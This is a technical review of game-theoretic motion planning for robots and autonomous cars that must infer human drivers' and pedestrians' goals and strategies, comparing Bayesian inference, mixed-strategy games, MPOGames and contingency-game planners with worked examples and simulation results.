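| A random goal from the learned prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

When the driver arrived first, maximum likelihood was hardly better than guessing a goal without using the driver's movement. Starting the search from the learned prior helped little, because the prior only sets the starting point and the search then moves to whatever fits best.

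The second row also uses a single goal but has few collisions, so most of the improvement came from combining the movement with a good prior, and less from keeping the whole distribution. The prior probably helps by ruling out places where no driver goes, such as a point just ahead of the car. Once only two destinations are plausible, a slight turn is enough to tell them apart.

The percentages for the first group are consistent with a total of 129 encounters, which would mean the top two rows differ by one collision. Planning with the whole distribution had a clearer advantage when the robot arrived first. When the robot planned with only the most probable goal and the cars arrived almost together, it was sometimes overconfident, and both cars accelerated and then had to brake. Planning with the whole distribution avoided this.

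When the driver turned left first, both Bayesian methods had lower costs than the alternatives, so timid driving alone does not explain why they were safer. When the driver went straight, planning with the most probable goal gave the lowest costs, while planning with the whole distribution made the robot needlessly cautious in a few encounters. The merging traffic case shows how a robot can plan with more than one hypothesis.

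These results depend on the prior being right. The test drivers' goals came from the same distribution as the training data, and their movements came from the game that the robot was solving. If most drivers turn left at a junction on weekday mornings but not at weekends, a prior learned from weekend traffic would mislead the robot on weekday mornings.

### When the movement carries no information

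Liu and colleagues also tested whether the method stays uncertain when a driver's behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. One car follows another in a single lane, and the rear driver prefers a speed near either 6 or 14 metres per second. If the front car is faster than the rear driver's preferred speed, the rear driver's speed reveals the preference, and the method returned a narrow distribution around it. If the front car is in the way, the method returned a wide distribution with two peaks, close to the prior.

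A driver who is stuck behind a car doing 10 metres per second and keeps up with it probably doesn't prefer 6, since they could fall back. An exact calculation would remove most of the lower peak in that case and keep both peaks only when the car ahead is slower.

An earlier experiment in Liu's master's thesis shows a more dangerous error. Liu trained a simple version on a single driver whose speeds ranged from 0.2 to 17.9 metres per second, then gave it constant speeds outside that range. The predicted preferences were suitably spread out for speeds below the range, but narrow and wrong for speeds above it. A learned distribution can therefore be as overconfident as a point estimate when a driver behaves in a way the training data did not include.

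### Adding a camera

A driver who has just come into view has no recorded movement, but may have a turn signal on, so Jain and colleagues also gave the encoder a camera image. The game solver cannot produce images, so they added a second decoder that reconstructs the image's main features from the same $z$. If left turns often occur with a certain appearance in the data, the networks learn to represent both with similar values of $z$, and the image alone can indicate the goal.

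They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. In the first experiment, colour stood in for a turn signal: blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. With images, the robot inferred the other car's goal as soon as the car appeared. Without them, it had to wait until the car's movement made the goal clear, and in one example it had by then committed to passing on the wrong side and had to brake hard.

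In 500 simulations per version, when the other driver arrived first and turned left, the collision rate was 0.0% with images and 1.57% without. The images also reduced unnecessary steering, especially when the other driver was going straight and the robot had no reason to swerve. Real turn signals are less informative than these colours, because people forget to use them or leave them on.

The second experiment used a weaker cue. A fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which couldn't turn left because of a height limit, and the rest were cars, which turned left or went straight equally often. Before looking at the vehicle, a robot should put the probability that it will go straight at 60%. Seeing a truck raises this to 100%, and seeing a car lowers it to 50%. The robot with images steered less around trucks, as expected. It also collided with left-turning cars less often, in 0.58% of encounters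 compared with 1.73%. These rates would correspond to one and three collisions in 173 encounters, which are too few to show a difference.

A camera could also pick up signs of a person's strategy, such as a driver flashing their headlights to let the robot go. The driver's destination hasn't changed, but the decoder can only output goals, so the method would have to treat the flash as evidence about where the driver is heading.

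### Behaviour as a distribution

In the doorway game's third equilibrium, each party plays a *mixed strategy*, meaning it chooses at random whether to go. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) give every agent a mixed strategy that is a probability distribution over whole trajectories. They then estimate the cost functions under which recorded trajectories look like draws from those distributions.

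Each agent has a *nominal strategy* $q_i$, the distribution of paths it would take if nobody else were there. In equilibrium, its actual strategy is

$$p_i^* = \arg\min_{p_i} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}_{p_i,\, p_j^*}\big[\ell_\theta(\tau_i, \tau_j)\big] + D_{KL}(p_i \,\Vert\, q_i).$$

The function $\ell_\theta$ is a neural network that takes two trajectories and returns a cost, so $\theta$ stands for the network's many weights. The agent tries to avoid pairs of trajectories with a high cost while staying close to what it would have done alone.

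The solver comes from *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*. It draws sample paths for every agent from the nominal strategies. It then updates one agent at a time, giving each path a new probability:

$$p_i(\tau) \propto q_i(\tau)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}_{p_j}\big[\ell_\theta(\tau, \tau_j)\big]\Big).$$

This is noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, except that the paths start with their nominal probabilities instead of equal ones. The 2024 paper proves that the update is the agent's best response to the others and that repeating it leads to a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires both agents in a pair to have the same collision cost, which an arbitrary neural network doesn't guarantee.

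Sun and colleagues trained the model on 50 simulated encounters between five agents, in two stages. First, a variational autoencoder learned the nominal strategies, which took 4 minutes. Its decoder takes an agent's last 10 positions and its goal, and produces possible paths for the next 30 time steps. This stage looks at one agent at a time, so it learns nothing about interaction. The second stage took 14 minutes. It solved the game for each recorded situation and adjusted the cost network to reduce

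$$\sum_k w_k\, \lVert \bar\tau - \tau_k \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the path the agent took and $w_k$ is the probability the solver gave to sample path $\tau_k$.

This measure is convenient, but it can discourage the kind of distribution the method is designed to represent. Suppose people pass 1 metre to the left of a point half the time and 1 metre to the right the other half. A model that correctly gives each side a probability of 50% has an average squared error of 2 square metres, while a model that predicts everybody will pass through the middle has an error of 1 square metre. The nominal strategies limit this problem if they contain few paths down the middle, since the second stage only changes the probabilities of paths that the first stage produces.

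### A robot among four other agents

In the test, a robot and four simulated agents started on a circle with a radius of 4 metres, and each headed for the opposite side. The four agents used the game solver from the crossing case, knew one another's costs, and assumed that the robot was using the same solver. The robot did not have their solver or know the form of their costs.

| Robot's method | Collision rate |
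|---|---|
| Knows everyone's costs | 0% |
| Knows the form of the costs and draws the weights at random from the right range | 2% |
| Learned mixed strategies | 1% |
| Learned mixed strategies, with noisy measurements | 2% |
| Nominal strategies only | 8% |
| Ignores the other agents | 17% |

The nominal strategies already predict paths from recent movement, so the drop from 8% to 1% suggests that the learned interaction cost is useful. The robot took 0.08 seconds per time step, compared with 0.20 seconds for the agents' own solver.

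Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with one that infers costs during the encounter, such as the Bayesian method. The tasks also differ, since the mixed-strategy model takes an agent's goal as given, while the task at the junction is to infer it. Neither method has been tested with people, though Sun and colleagues plan to use real robots and recordings of human trajectories.

The robot turns its mixed strategy into movement by following the average of the distribution, which carries the same risk of collision as averaging equilibria.

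### Several goals or several actions

Both methods can produce a prediction with two peaks, but the peaks have different meanings. At the junction, they are two places where the driver may be going. Liu and colleagues describe a solver that returns one solution for each $\theta$, so the method approximates the joint posterior by

$$p(\theta, k \mid x) \approx q(\theta \mid x) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = k(\theta), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

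where $q(\theta \mid x)$ is the learned distribution over goals and $k(\theta)$ is the equilibrium that the solver happens to find. The remaining strategies open to a driver with that goal get no probability.

As in the doorway example, leaving out a strategy can also distort the estimate of the objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers going straight approach at an average of 10 metres per second, those who mean to turn left ahead of the robot at 9, and those who mean to wait before turning left at 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The robot measures a speed of 9. If half of drivers go straight and those turning left are equally likely to go first or wait, the probability that this driver is going straight is 55%. If the solver finds only the equilibrium in which left-turning drivers wait, that probability becomes 98%. The robot would then drive on, although there is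 a 45% chance that the driver is about to turn in front of it.

The simulations would rarely reveal this error, because the drivers' movements came from the same kind of solver as the robot's, so the robot and the driver would usually find the same passing order.

In the mixed-strategy model, the peaks are different things one person might do with the same objective. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* explicitly assumes that everyone knows everyone's objectives, and its peaks come from the equilibrium. The 2025 version learns the cost from data but keeps one estimate of $\theta$ and uses the same cost network for everyone. People can differ only in their nominal strategies, which depend on their recent movement.

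So the model does represent several strategies under one objective, but it treats them as random choices that the agents make independently within a single equilibrium. It gives no probability to the other equilibria. Suppose that two people meet in a corridor, that each would use the left or right half equally often if alone, and that ending up in the same half costs both of them 4. The formula for $p_i^*$ then has three equilibria:

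| Equilibrium | First person takes the left half | Second person takes the left half | Chance of both in the same half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First person left, second right | 98% | 2% | 4% |
| First person right, second left | 2% | 98% | 4% |

A robot that gave the last two equilibria equal probability would also predict that the person is equally likely to take either half. But its model would link the two choices, so it would only have to infer which half the person is taking. In the first equilibrium, the robot has nothing to infer, because the person's choice is not evidence of an agreement with the robot. The solver starts from the nominal strategies. If they are exactly even, it stays at the first equilibrium, and if one slightly favors a side, it moves to one of the other two. Either way, it doesn't report that the other equilibria exist.

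A larger network alone would not add the missing equilibria to the Bayesian method. A designer could let the decoder output a starting point for the solver along with the goal, so that different values of $z$ lead to different equilibria. But a small change in the starting point usually leaves the solver at the same equilibrium, so the loss doesn't change and training gets no signal about how to adjust the starting point. The alternative is to find several equilibria for each goal and learn how often people follow each one, but this would multiply the number of games to solve during training, which already takes 14 hours. The recordings would also have to include people with the same goal who settled on different equilibria.

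## Merging into one lane: planning against several possible strategies

Two cars are approaching the point where their lanes merge. The robot car has not yet inferred whether the other driver means to go first or yield, but it must still act. *MPOGames* (So, Drews and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that weighs each possible action against every equilibrium the driver may be following. The planner builds on MMELQGames, which was introduced in *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022).

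### Games between imperfect players

Both methods assume that drivers are noisily rational, and both represent this with a *maximum-entropy game*. Each player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$, a probability distribution over its actions, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[J_i] - \frac{1}{\beta} H(\pi_i), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_u \pi(u) \log \pi(u).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero for a player who always takes the same action, and largest for one who takes every action equally often. Suppose that one action costs 1, another costs 2, and $\beta = 1$. Always taking the lower-cost action gives a total of 1. Taking it 73% of the time raises the average cost to 1.27, but subtracting the entropy of 0.58 brings the total down to 0.69. This split gives the lowest possible total, and the formula for noisy rationality gives the same 73%.

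Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) proved in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* that this match holds for games. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus exactly when every player is noisily rational given the others' policies. The bonus is a mathematical device and does not imply that drivers enjoy being unpredictable. As $\beta$ grows, the bonus shrinks and the players' policies approach an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

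When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, each player's policy is a Gaussian centred on the action from the ordinary game. For other games, Mehr and colleagues approximate the costs by quadratic functions around one trajectory, solve the resulting game, and repeat, much like the solver in the crossing case. This approximation can represent only one equilibrium, because the exponential of a negative quadratic has a single peak. The model therefore predicts one course of action for a driver, with some variation around it.

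In a maximum-entropy game, the probability of each action depends on the costs of all the others, so distant alternatives matter in a way they do not for a local equilibrium in an ordinary game. If going first and yielding both have low costs for a driver, the true policy has two peaks, and an approximation around "yield" leaves out the peak at "go first".

### Following someone who may go left or right

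So and colleagues show the effect in a game small enough to solve exactly. A robot and another agent start at 0 on a line, and both make one move at the same moment. The other agent wants to end up near +1 or −1, with a slight preference for +1. The robot wants to end up near the other agent. If the robot moves by $u_R$ and the other agent by $u_H$, the robot's cost is

$$\tfrac12 u_R^2 + \tfrac32 (u_R - u_H)^2 .$$

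There are two local equilibria. In the first, the other agent moves to +0.73 and the robot to +0.55. In the second, they move the same distances to the left. A solver that keeps only one equilibrium therefore sends the robot the full distance to one side, even when the other agent's preference is slight.

If the other agent is equally likely to go either way, the robot does better by staying in the middle:

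| Robot's move | Cost if the other agent goes right | Cost if it goes left | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.55 | 0.20 | 2.61 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

This is hedging, and the exact solution does the same. With the preference used in the paper, the other agent goes right with probability 0.52 and left with probability 0.48, and the robot's average move is about 0.03 to the right. The paper's formula gives 0.01, but the costs it states give 0.03. MPOGames also puts the robot at about 0.

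### A hidden variable for the driver's choice

Solving a realistic maximum-entropy game exactly would take too long. If each of four agents has three kinds of behaviour, a solver has to consider 81 combinations at every time step. MMELQGames avoids this by assuming that the other drivers have all settled on one equilibrium, $z$, and mistakenly believe that the robot knows which one it is. They therefore act as they normally would in $z$, so the robot needs only one set of predictions per equilibrium.

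The robot then works in four steps:

1. It finds several local equilibria. MMELQGames runs its solver from different starting points in parallel and merges duplicate solutions. In MPOGames, the designers supply starting points that lead to the equilibria they know about.
2. It gives each equilibrium a prior probability, $b_0(z) \propto \exp(-\beta \sum_i V_i^z)$, where $V_i^z$ is agent $i$'s total cost in that equilibrium. Equilibria that are cheap for everybody start out more probable.
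3. It observes what the other drivers do, $u_t$, and updates its belief by $b_{t+1}(z) \propto \pi^z(u_t)\, b_t(z)$, where $\pi^z$ is their policy in equilibrium $z$.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under this belief, carries it out, and repeats the process.

The prior in step 2 serves the same purpose as the social norm at the shared table. MMELQGames can also base the prior on the robot's costs alone, which favors the equilibria that are best for the robot. This is a risky default on a road because other drivers have little reason to choose an equilibrium that suits the robot.

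In the crossing method, Peters and colleagues set the noise by hand, whereas step 3 derives it from the costs. The model predicts little scatter where a small deviation would raise the cost a lot, and more where it would hardly change the cost. Near a merge point, where both equilibria predict similar movement, So and colleagues compared the two approaches. With hand-set noise, the robot's belief in the correct equilibrium started to fall again, even though the driver's costs in the wrong one were much higher.

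MMELQGames uses only people's last few actions, so it can adjust faster than the crossing method if they switch equilibria partway through. But this shorter memory makes its belief more sensitive to noise.

Both planners, like the crossing method, may miss some equilibria, though a more systematic search like that of Bhatt and colleagues could help.

### Putting the objective into the same variable

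Up to this point, every value of $z$ has been an equilibrium of a single game with known costs. The update in step 3 works just as well if the values of $z$ also differ in the driver's costs. The designers list pairs $(\theta, k)$, the robot solves a game for each pair, and the belief becomes the joint posterior:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta, k) \propto \pi^{\theta,k}(u_t)\; b_t(\theta, k).$$

Related planners use hidden variables this way. In *PODDP* (Qiu, Zhao and Baker, 2019), the hidden variable can stand for different costs or dynamics, or for whether another driver intends to yield. The planner in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) keeps a joint belief over a driver's level of distraction, a continuous variable, and which of two lanes the driver prefers.

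The prior from step 2 compares total costs, which are not comparable between people with different objectives. If hurried people have larger cost weights, they have higher costs in every equilibrium, and the formula would assign hurry a low probability. The designers can avoid this by using the formula only to divide probability among the equilibria for each objective, and setting $p(\theta)$ separately.

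The MPOGames experiments do not include this extension, because the robot knows everyone's costs. In practice, according to So and colleagues, a robot would have to estimate them, for example by inverse reinforcement learning. One option is the method from Mehr and colleagues, which adjusts the cost weights until the model's behaviour matches the demonstrations on average. If real drivers keep further apart than the modelled ones, it raises the weight that penalises closeness. However, it returns only one estimate for each weight, and the robot would need several candidates to form a joint belief.

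### Deciding whether to enter the doorway

After its first measurement, the robot at the doorway assigned a probability of 0.53 to "hurried, yields" and 0.41 to "relaxed, first", with the remaining 0.06 split between the other two pairs. Suppose the robot's penalty for going is 10 if the person goes first and 0 otherwise, and its penalty for waiting is 3.

A robot that acts on the most probable pair of objective and strategy assumes that the person is in a hurry and will yield. It goes ahead because it expects no penalty for doing so.

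A robot that uses the whole belief adds up the probabilities of the pairs in which the person goes first. They total 43%, so going has an expected cost of about 4.3. Waiting has a cost of 3, so the robot should wait, even though the person is probably yielding. With these costs, it should go only if the chance that the person goes first is below 30%.

The most probable pair can contain the less probable strategy. If "hurried, yields" had a probability of 0.4 and the two pairs with "first" had 0.3 each, a robot that planned for only the most probable pair would enter the doorway, despite a 60% chance of meeting the person there.

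The second measurement, 1.15, raised the chance that the person was going first to 78%. The robot that acted on the most probable pair would now switch plans and stop, possibly in the doorway, while the robot that weighed all four pairs would keep waiting.

### QMDP and the value of information

This calculation treats going and waiting as final, but a real robot can wait briefly, observe the person again and then decide. This makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which part of the situation is hidden and the robot learns about it as it acts. Solving a POMDP exactly is usually impractical because the robot would have to plan for everything it might observe.

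MPOGames uses an approximation called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It assumes that the robot will know $z$ for certain after its next action. The robot therefore chooses the action $u$ that minimises

$$\sum_z b_t(z)\, \big[\, \ell^z(x_t, u) + V^z_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \,\big],$$

where $\ell^z$ is the cost of the next step and $V^z_{t+1}$ is the robot's cost from then on if it knows $z$. The solver has already computed an approximation of $V^z$ while finding equilibrium $z$, so the decision takes no longer when the robot plans further ahead. The robot can update its belief and its action much more often than it solves the games.

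Suppose that waiting for one moment at the doorway has a cost of 0.5. QMDP assumes that the robot will then know what the person is doing. If the person is going first, letting them through adds a cost of 2, as in the original doorway table. If the person is yielding, the robot goes at no further cost. The probability that the person is going first is 0.43, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 + 0.43 × 2, or about 1.4. This estimate is too optimistic, because the robot is still only 78% sure after the second measurement.

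The more serious problem is that QMDP assigns no value to gaining information, because it assumes the information will arrive whatever the robot does. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) illustrate this in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* with a well-known puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 100 points, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. Opening a door at random earns 50 points on average, while listening first earns 99.

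With these numbers, a player using QMDP would listen, because QMDP assumes the player will know where the tiger is after any action that leaves the doors closed. Arora and colleagues conclude that the player would never listen, which is wrong here but becomes true if the player can also stand still without losing points. QMDP then values standing still at 100 points and listening at 99, so the player stands still forever and never learns where the tiger is.

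A robot car could likewise edge forward before a merge to see whether the other driver slows down, but QMDP would not choose an action in order to learn from it. Hu and Fisac designed a planner that can, because it predicts how each action would change the robot's later belief. It probes the driver only as far as this lowers the robot's expected cost. Qiu and colleagues plan over a tree of possible observations, which also accounts for what the robot would learn, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of observations. Plans that branch only once, covered in the next case, are a compromise that takes less computation.

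### Three planners at a simulated merge

So and colleagues simulated two cars merging into one lane. Each car's cost covered staying near the centre of its lane, keeping to a target speed, remaining on the road and avoiding a collision. The robot planned 3 seconds ahead, and the game had two equilibria, one for each order of merging. The researchers compared three versions of the robot:

- With *no inference*, the robot picks one equilibrium and assumes that the other driver has the same one in mind.
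- With *most likely mode*, it infers which equilibrium the driver is following and acts on the most probable one, as in the crossing case.
- With *MPOGames*, it makes the same inference but weighs both equilibria.

Without inference, the robot merged successfully only if it had picked the right equilibrium. The robot and the other driver collided if each expected the other to yield, and both stopped if each expected the other to go first. The robot froze even though it modelled the other driver's reactions, because it was planning around the wrong one.

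Both versions with inference merged successfully when the other driver followed an equilibrium exactly. When the researchers disturbed the other car's controls so that the belief hovered around 50%, the most likely equilibrium kept changing. The robot that followed it accelerated and braked jerkily, while MPOGames moved smoothly. In the game on a line, moving the belief from 49% to 51% would swing a robot that follows the most likely equilibrium from −0.55 to +0.55, while one that plans like MPOGames would move by about 0.02.

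The movement is smooth partly because the planner approximates each $V^z$ by a quadratic function. The action that minimises a weighted sum of these quadratics is a weighted average of the best actions for each equilibrium. An intermediate speed is reasonable some distance before a merge, but elsewhere averaging can be dangerous, which is why Peters and colleagues rejected it. The full expected cost would include a collision on the averaged path, but quadratic approximations around two safe paths may omit it.

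MMELQGames is explicitly limited to cases where the robot has one best response to its uncertainty, and leaves cases with several best responses to future work. When there are several, the robot's safety depends on its belief becoming certain enough to choose one before it runs out of room to merge.

### Tests on one-tenth-scale cars

The researchers repeated the merge with two real cars, one tenth of full size, and tracked them with cameras. Each car was driven by one of four algorithms: the two versions with inference, one that always expected to yield, and one that never expected to. They ran ten trials of each pairing from the same starting positions and counted a trial as successful if both cars reached the shared lane without colliding or stopping.

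| Pairing | Successful merges |
|---|---|
| Both cars always yield | 0 of 10 |
| One always yields, the other never does | 10 of 10 |
| Neither car yields | 2 of 10 |
| Most likely mode, with each of the four types | 10 of 10 each |
| MPOGames, with each of the four types | 10 of 10 each |

When both cars always yielded, they stopped before the merge point, and after a long delay noise caused one of them to go. Only the pairing in which neither yielded had collisions. It succeeded twice, both times when differences between the cars had put one well ahead of the other.

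The table strongly supports inferring the other car's strategy, but it gives no evidence that hedging leads to more successful merges, since acting on the most likely mode succeeded just as often. The two approaches again differed in how the cars moved. When both cars acted on the most likely mode, their accelerations oscillated widely because each was responding to slightly old information about the other, so both kept switching plans at the same time. Two cars running MPOGames had the same delay but moved more steadily. The same contrast appeared in runs with a wave-like disturbance added to one car's controls to make its intentions hard to read. The paper shows these differences in plots of example runs, without averages over the trials.

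Pairing two MPOGames cars also tests the assumption that the other driver has already settled on an equilibrium. Neither car had settled on one, yet all ten merges succeeded. A person waiting to see what the robot does would be in a similar position, but the experiments did not include people.

### Blocking a faster car

Hedging can also help a robot whose objective conflicts with the other driver's. To test MMELQGames, So and colleagues simulated a race in which the front car had a lower top speed than the rear car. Each driver wanted to be as far ahead of the other as possible, and only the rear driver was responsible for avoiding a collision. The front car could stay ahead only by blocking, and the track was wide enough for the rear car to overtake on either side.

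The researchers gave the front car three different planners and had the rear car try each side:

| Front car's planner | Rear car tries one side | Rear car tries the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | Overtaken | Overtaken |
| Solver that keeps one equilibrium | Stays ahead | Overtaken |
| MMELQGames | Stays ahead | Stays ahead |

Iterated best response holds the rear car's path fixed while it improves the front car's. Moving into the rear car's way therefore appears to achieve nothing, so the front car never blocks. The solver that keeps one equilibrium does find blocking, but it starts each new calculation from its last solution. As a result, it kept predicting that the rear car would try the first side after that car had clearly turned towards the other.

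MMELQGames kept both possibilities. While the rear car's intention was unclear, the front car drove down the middle, where it could block either side. It moved across once the rear car's steering showed which side that car had chosen. Averaging the two plans does no harm here because the middle is a good position in this race. The rear car was also easier to read than a human racer might be, since it did not disguise which side it would take.

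## Driving scenarios: planning for the moment when intent becomes clear

A pedestrian has stopped in the middle of a road and may carry on to the right or turn back to the left. An experienced driver would slow a little rather than stop, leave room to pass on either side, and expect to know the pedestrian's direction within a second or so. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that lets a robot car do the same. The car follows a single plan until a *branching time* $t_b$, then continues with one of several plans, each made for a different hypothesis about the pedestrian's intent.

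### One plan that splits into several

Let each hypothesis $\theta$ be a possible objective, such as the side of the road the pedestrian wants to reach, and let $b(\theta)$ be its current probability. The robot plans a trajectory $\tau^R_\theta$ for every hypothesis by solving

$$\min_{\{\tau^R_\theta\}} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, J^R(\tau^R_\theta, \tau^H_\theta) \quad \text{subject to } u^R_{\theta,t} = u^R_{\theta',t} \ \text{ for all } \theta, \theta' \text{ and } t < t_b .$$

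The constraint makes the robot's controls $u^R$ the same in every plan until the branching time. Each version of the person minimises their own cost, $J^H_\theta(\tau^H_\theta, \tau^R_\theta)$, given the robot's plan for that hypothesis. Each plan must also avoid a collision with its own version of the person, however improbable that version is. As in the highway case, the solver combines the KKT conditions of the robot and every version of the person, and searches for a local equilibrium.

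Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pedestrian will go right with probability 0.8. The car can shift sideways twice before it reaches them, by at most 1.4 metres each time. It has to end up 1 metre to the left if they go right, and 1 metre to the right if they go left. The penalty is the sum of the squared shifts.

| When the plan branches | First shift | Second shift if the pedestrian goes right | Second shift if they go left |
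|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with the robot taking the likelier branch | 0.5 m left | 0.5 m left | 1.5 m right, which is too far |
| After the first shift | 0.3 m left | 0.7 m left | 1.3 m right |
| Never | The car stops | – | – |

If the plan branches immediately, the constraint disappears and the robot has a separate plan for each hypothesis. These plans begin with different moves, so the robot has to pick one as if it already knew what the pedestrian will do. In this example, there is a 20% chance that the robot can't get out of the way.

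If the plan never branches, the car plans as if it will never learn anything more. It then needs a single path that is safe for both directions, and since no such path exists, it stops.

Branching after the first shift avoids both problems. The car first moves towards the likelier side, but only so far that it can still reach the other. If the pedestrian were 95% likely to go right, the plan would limit the first shift to 0.4 metres, rather than the otherwise optimal 0.45, because the car could not get back from any further.

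Peters and colleagues compared plans for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian. Plans that branched at the fifth time step had a lower average cost than plans that did not branch within the 25-step horizon. Their cost was especially low when the pedestrian started near the centre of the road, because walking in either direction would take the pedestrian out of the way by the time the car arrived.

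### Estimating the branching time

The robot does not know when the person's intent will become clear, so it estimates $t_b$ from its last plan. It takes the movement it predicted for each hypothesis, treats it as if it were a series of real observations, and updates its belief step by step. It then records when the belief becomes nearly certain:

$$t_b = \max_\theta\ \min\{k \ge 2 : \mathcal{H}(b^\theta_k) \le 0.25\} .$$

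Here $b^\theta_k$ is the belief after $k$ imagined observations of a person with objective $\theta$. With two hypotheses, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split, and an entropy of 0.25 means the robot is about 96% sure.

Suppose the pedestrian's two predicted positions are 0.1 metres apart at the first observation, 0.2 at the second, 0.3 at the third and so on, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the robot initially considered "left" and "right" equally likely, it would be 85% sure after three observations and 98% sure after four, so it would branch after the fourth. If it already gave "right" a probability of 90%, it would need three observations to confirm that, but five to find out that the pedestrian was going left. The formula uses the larger number so that the robot has time to discover its mistake.

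This protection fails when the robot is very confident. If it is 98% sure of the wrong direction, its entropy is already below the threshold, so the estimate drops to its minimum of two steps. The plan still includes a branch for the other direction, but the robot may have left little time to prepare for it.

The estimate also assumes that the person follows the predicted path exactly and doesn't replan. Both assumptions save computing time because the robot can reuse its last solution.

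### Safety and efficiency in simulation

Peters and colleagues tested the planner in two scenarios. In one, a car met the pedestrian in the road. In the other, a car tried to overtake a human-driven car that was behind slow traffic and might change lanes. Each simulation lasted 6 seconds. Across simulations, they used 70 starting positions for the other road users and five levels of noise in the robot's model of human movement. The robot initially assigned equal probability to both hypotheses and replanned every 0.2 seconds.

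The comparison included the two extremes, as well as a planner that assumed constant velocity and a contingency game that always branched after one step. Like QMDP, this game assumes that the robot will know the person's intent after its next action. Peters and colleagues also tested an "oracle" that was given the true branching time, which a real robot could not know.

The planner that acted on the most probable hypothesis and the one that assumed constant velocity failed significantly more often than the others, which all failed less than 1% of the time. The contingency game was more efficient than the planner that assumed its uncertainty would last. Most of this advantage depended on estimating the branching time, since always branching after one step was less efficient. The oracle was more efficient than the contingency game, so a better estimator could improve the results.

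In the example runs, early observations favored the wrong hypothesis. The robot that relied on them collided, and the one that planned as if it would get no further information braked hard until it was certain. The contingency planner avoided both the collision and the hard braking.

As in the crossing tests, the simulated people followed solutions of the robot's game, so the results do not show whether real pedestrians reveal their intentions at the predicted times. Designers must also supply the list of hypotheses, although a learned distribution like the one for left turns could help.

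### The 2020 forerunner

The planner that never branches resembles an earlier method from Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*. They also put several versions of each driver into one game, but used the probabilities to decide who should avoid whom. The robot minimises

$$J^R + \sum_\theta \frac{p_\theta}{1 - p_\theta}\, J^H_\theta ,$$

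where $p_\theta$ is the probability of version $\theta$. Only the other driver's versions have to avoid a collision. The robot keeps clear of them because it shares the cost of their evasive manoeuvres, a term that Laine and colleagues call "politeness". The weight on a version's cost is 1 at a probability of 50%, 99 at 99% and about 0.01 at 1%.

In one example, a fast car passes slow traffic in the next lane. It slows down to make room if a slow car is very likely to change lanes, drives past at full speed if this is very unlikely, and does something in between for intermediate probabilities. The drawback is that if a slow car does make an unlikely lane change, it has to do almost all the work of avoiding a collision, whereas a contingency game keeps a safe plan for every hypothesis.

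Another example shows a problem with using probabilities as weights. The robot is nearly certain that one car is approaching fast from behind and that another is about to move into the same lane. It compromises on a moderate speed, although it should give priority to avoiding the car moving in. Laine and colleagues suggest giving the car behind a lower weight, but the weights would then no longer represent probabilities.

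They set the probabilities by hand and computed single plans, without updating the robot's belief as it drove. Their prototype took 2 to 31 seconds to solve one game.

### When people become clear at different times

A single branching time works poorly if one pedestrian's intent becomes clear before another's, because the robot must either wait until both are clear or commit before the second is. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch several times. The plan first splits according to what the first pedestrian does, and each branch splits again when the robot expects the second pedestrian's intent to be clear.

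The researchers added a second pedestrian who started moving later and ran 100 simulations of each planner. The robot got past both people safely in 66% of simulations with the old planner and 94% with the new one. Both planners succeeded in 62 simulations, only the new one in 32, and only the old one in 4. Most failures occurred when the pedestrians were close together, which left little time between interactions.

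The new solver works on the combinations of hypotheses in parallel, then gradually brings their shared parts into agreement. This cut the average planning time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, which is still more than twice the 0.2-second time step. With four uncertain drivers and two hypotheses about each, which makes 16 combinations, the median planning time was 2.14 seconds.

*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) simplifies the computation in another way, by showing that one form of contingency game is a *potential game*. In a potential game, a single function captures every agent's incentives, so a solver can look for an equilibrium by minimising that function. Even so, the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) holds that the computation needed for games with branches limits their use in dense traffic.

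### Can a branch stand for a strategy?

In the published method, each branch represents a hypothesis about the person's objective. The hypothesis sets the person's costs and constraints, and the solver finds one equilibrium for it. The constraints also rule out some other equilibria, for example by requiring the car to pass behind the pedestrian.

A designer could still use branches for strategies. At the doorway, "relaxed, first" and "relaxed, yields" have the same costs, so the designer needs another way to keep the two branches apart. Starting the solver from different points might work, as in the crossing case, but both branches could converge to the same equilibrium. The designer could instead require the person to enter first in one branch and the robot to enter first in the other. The designer would then have to check that each result is still an equilibrium without that requirement,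 since a person in enough of a hurry would never yield.

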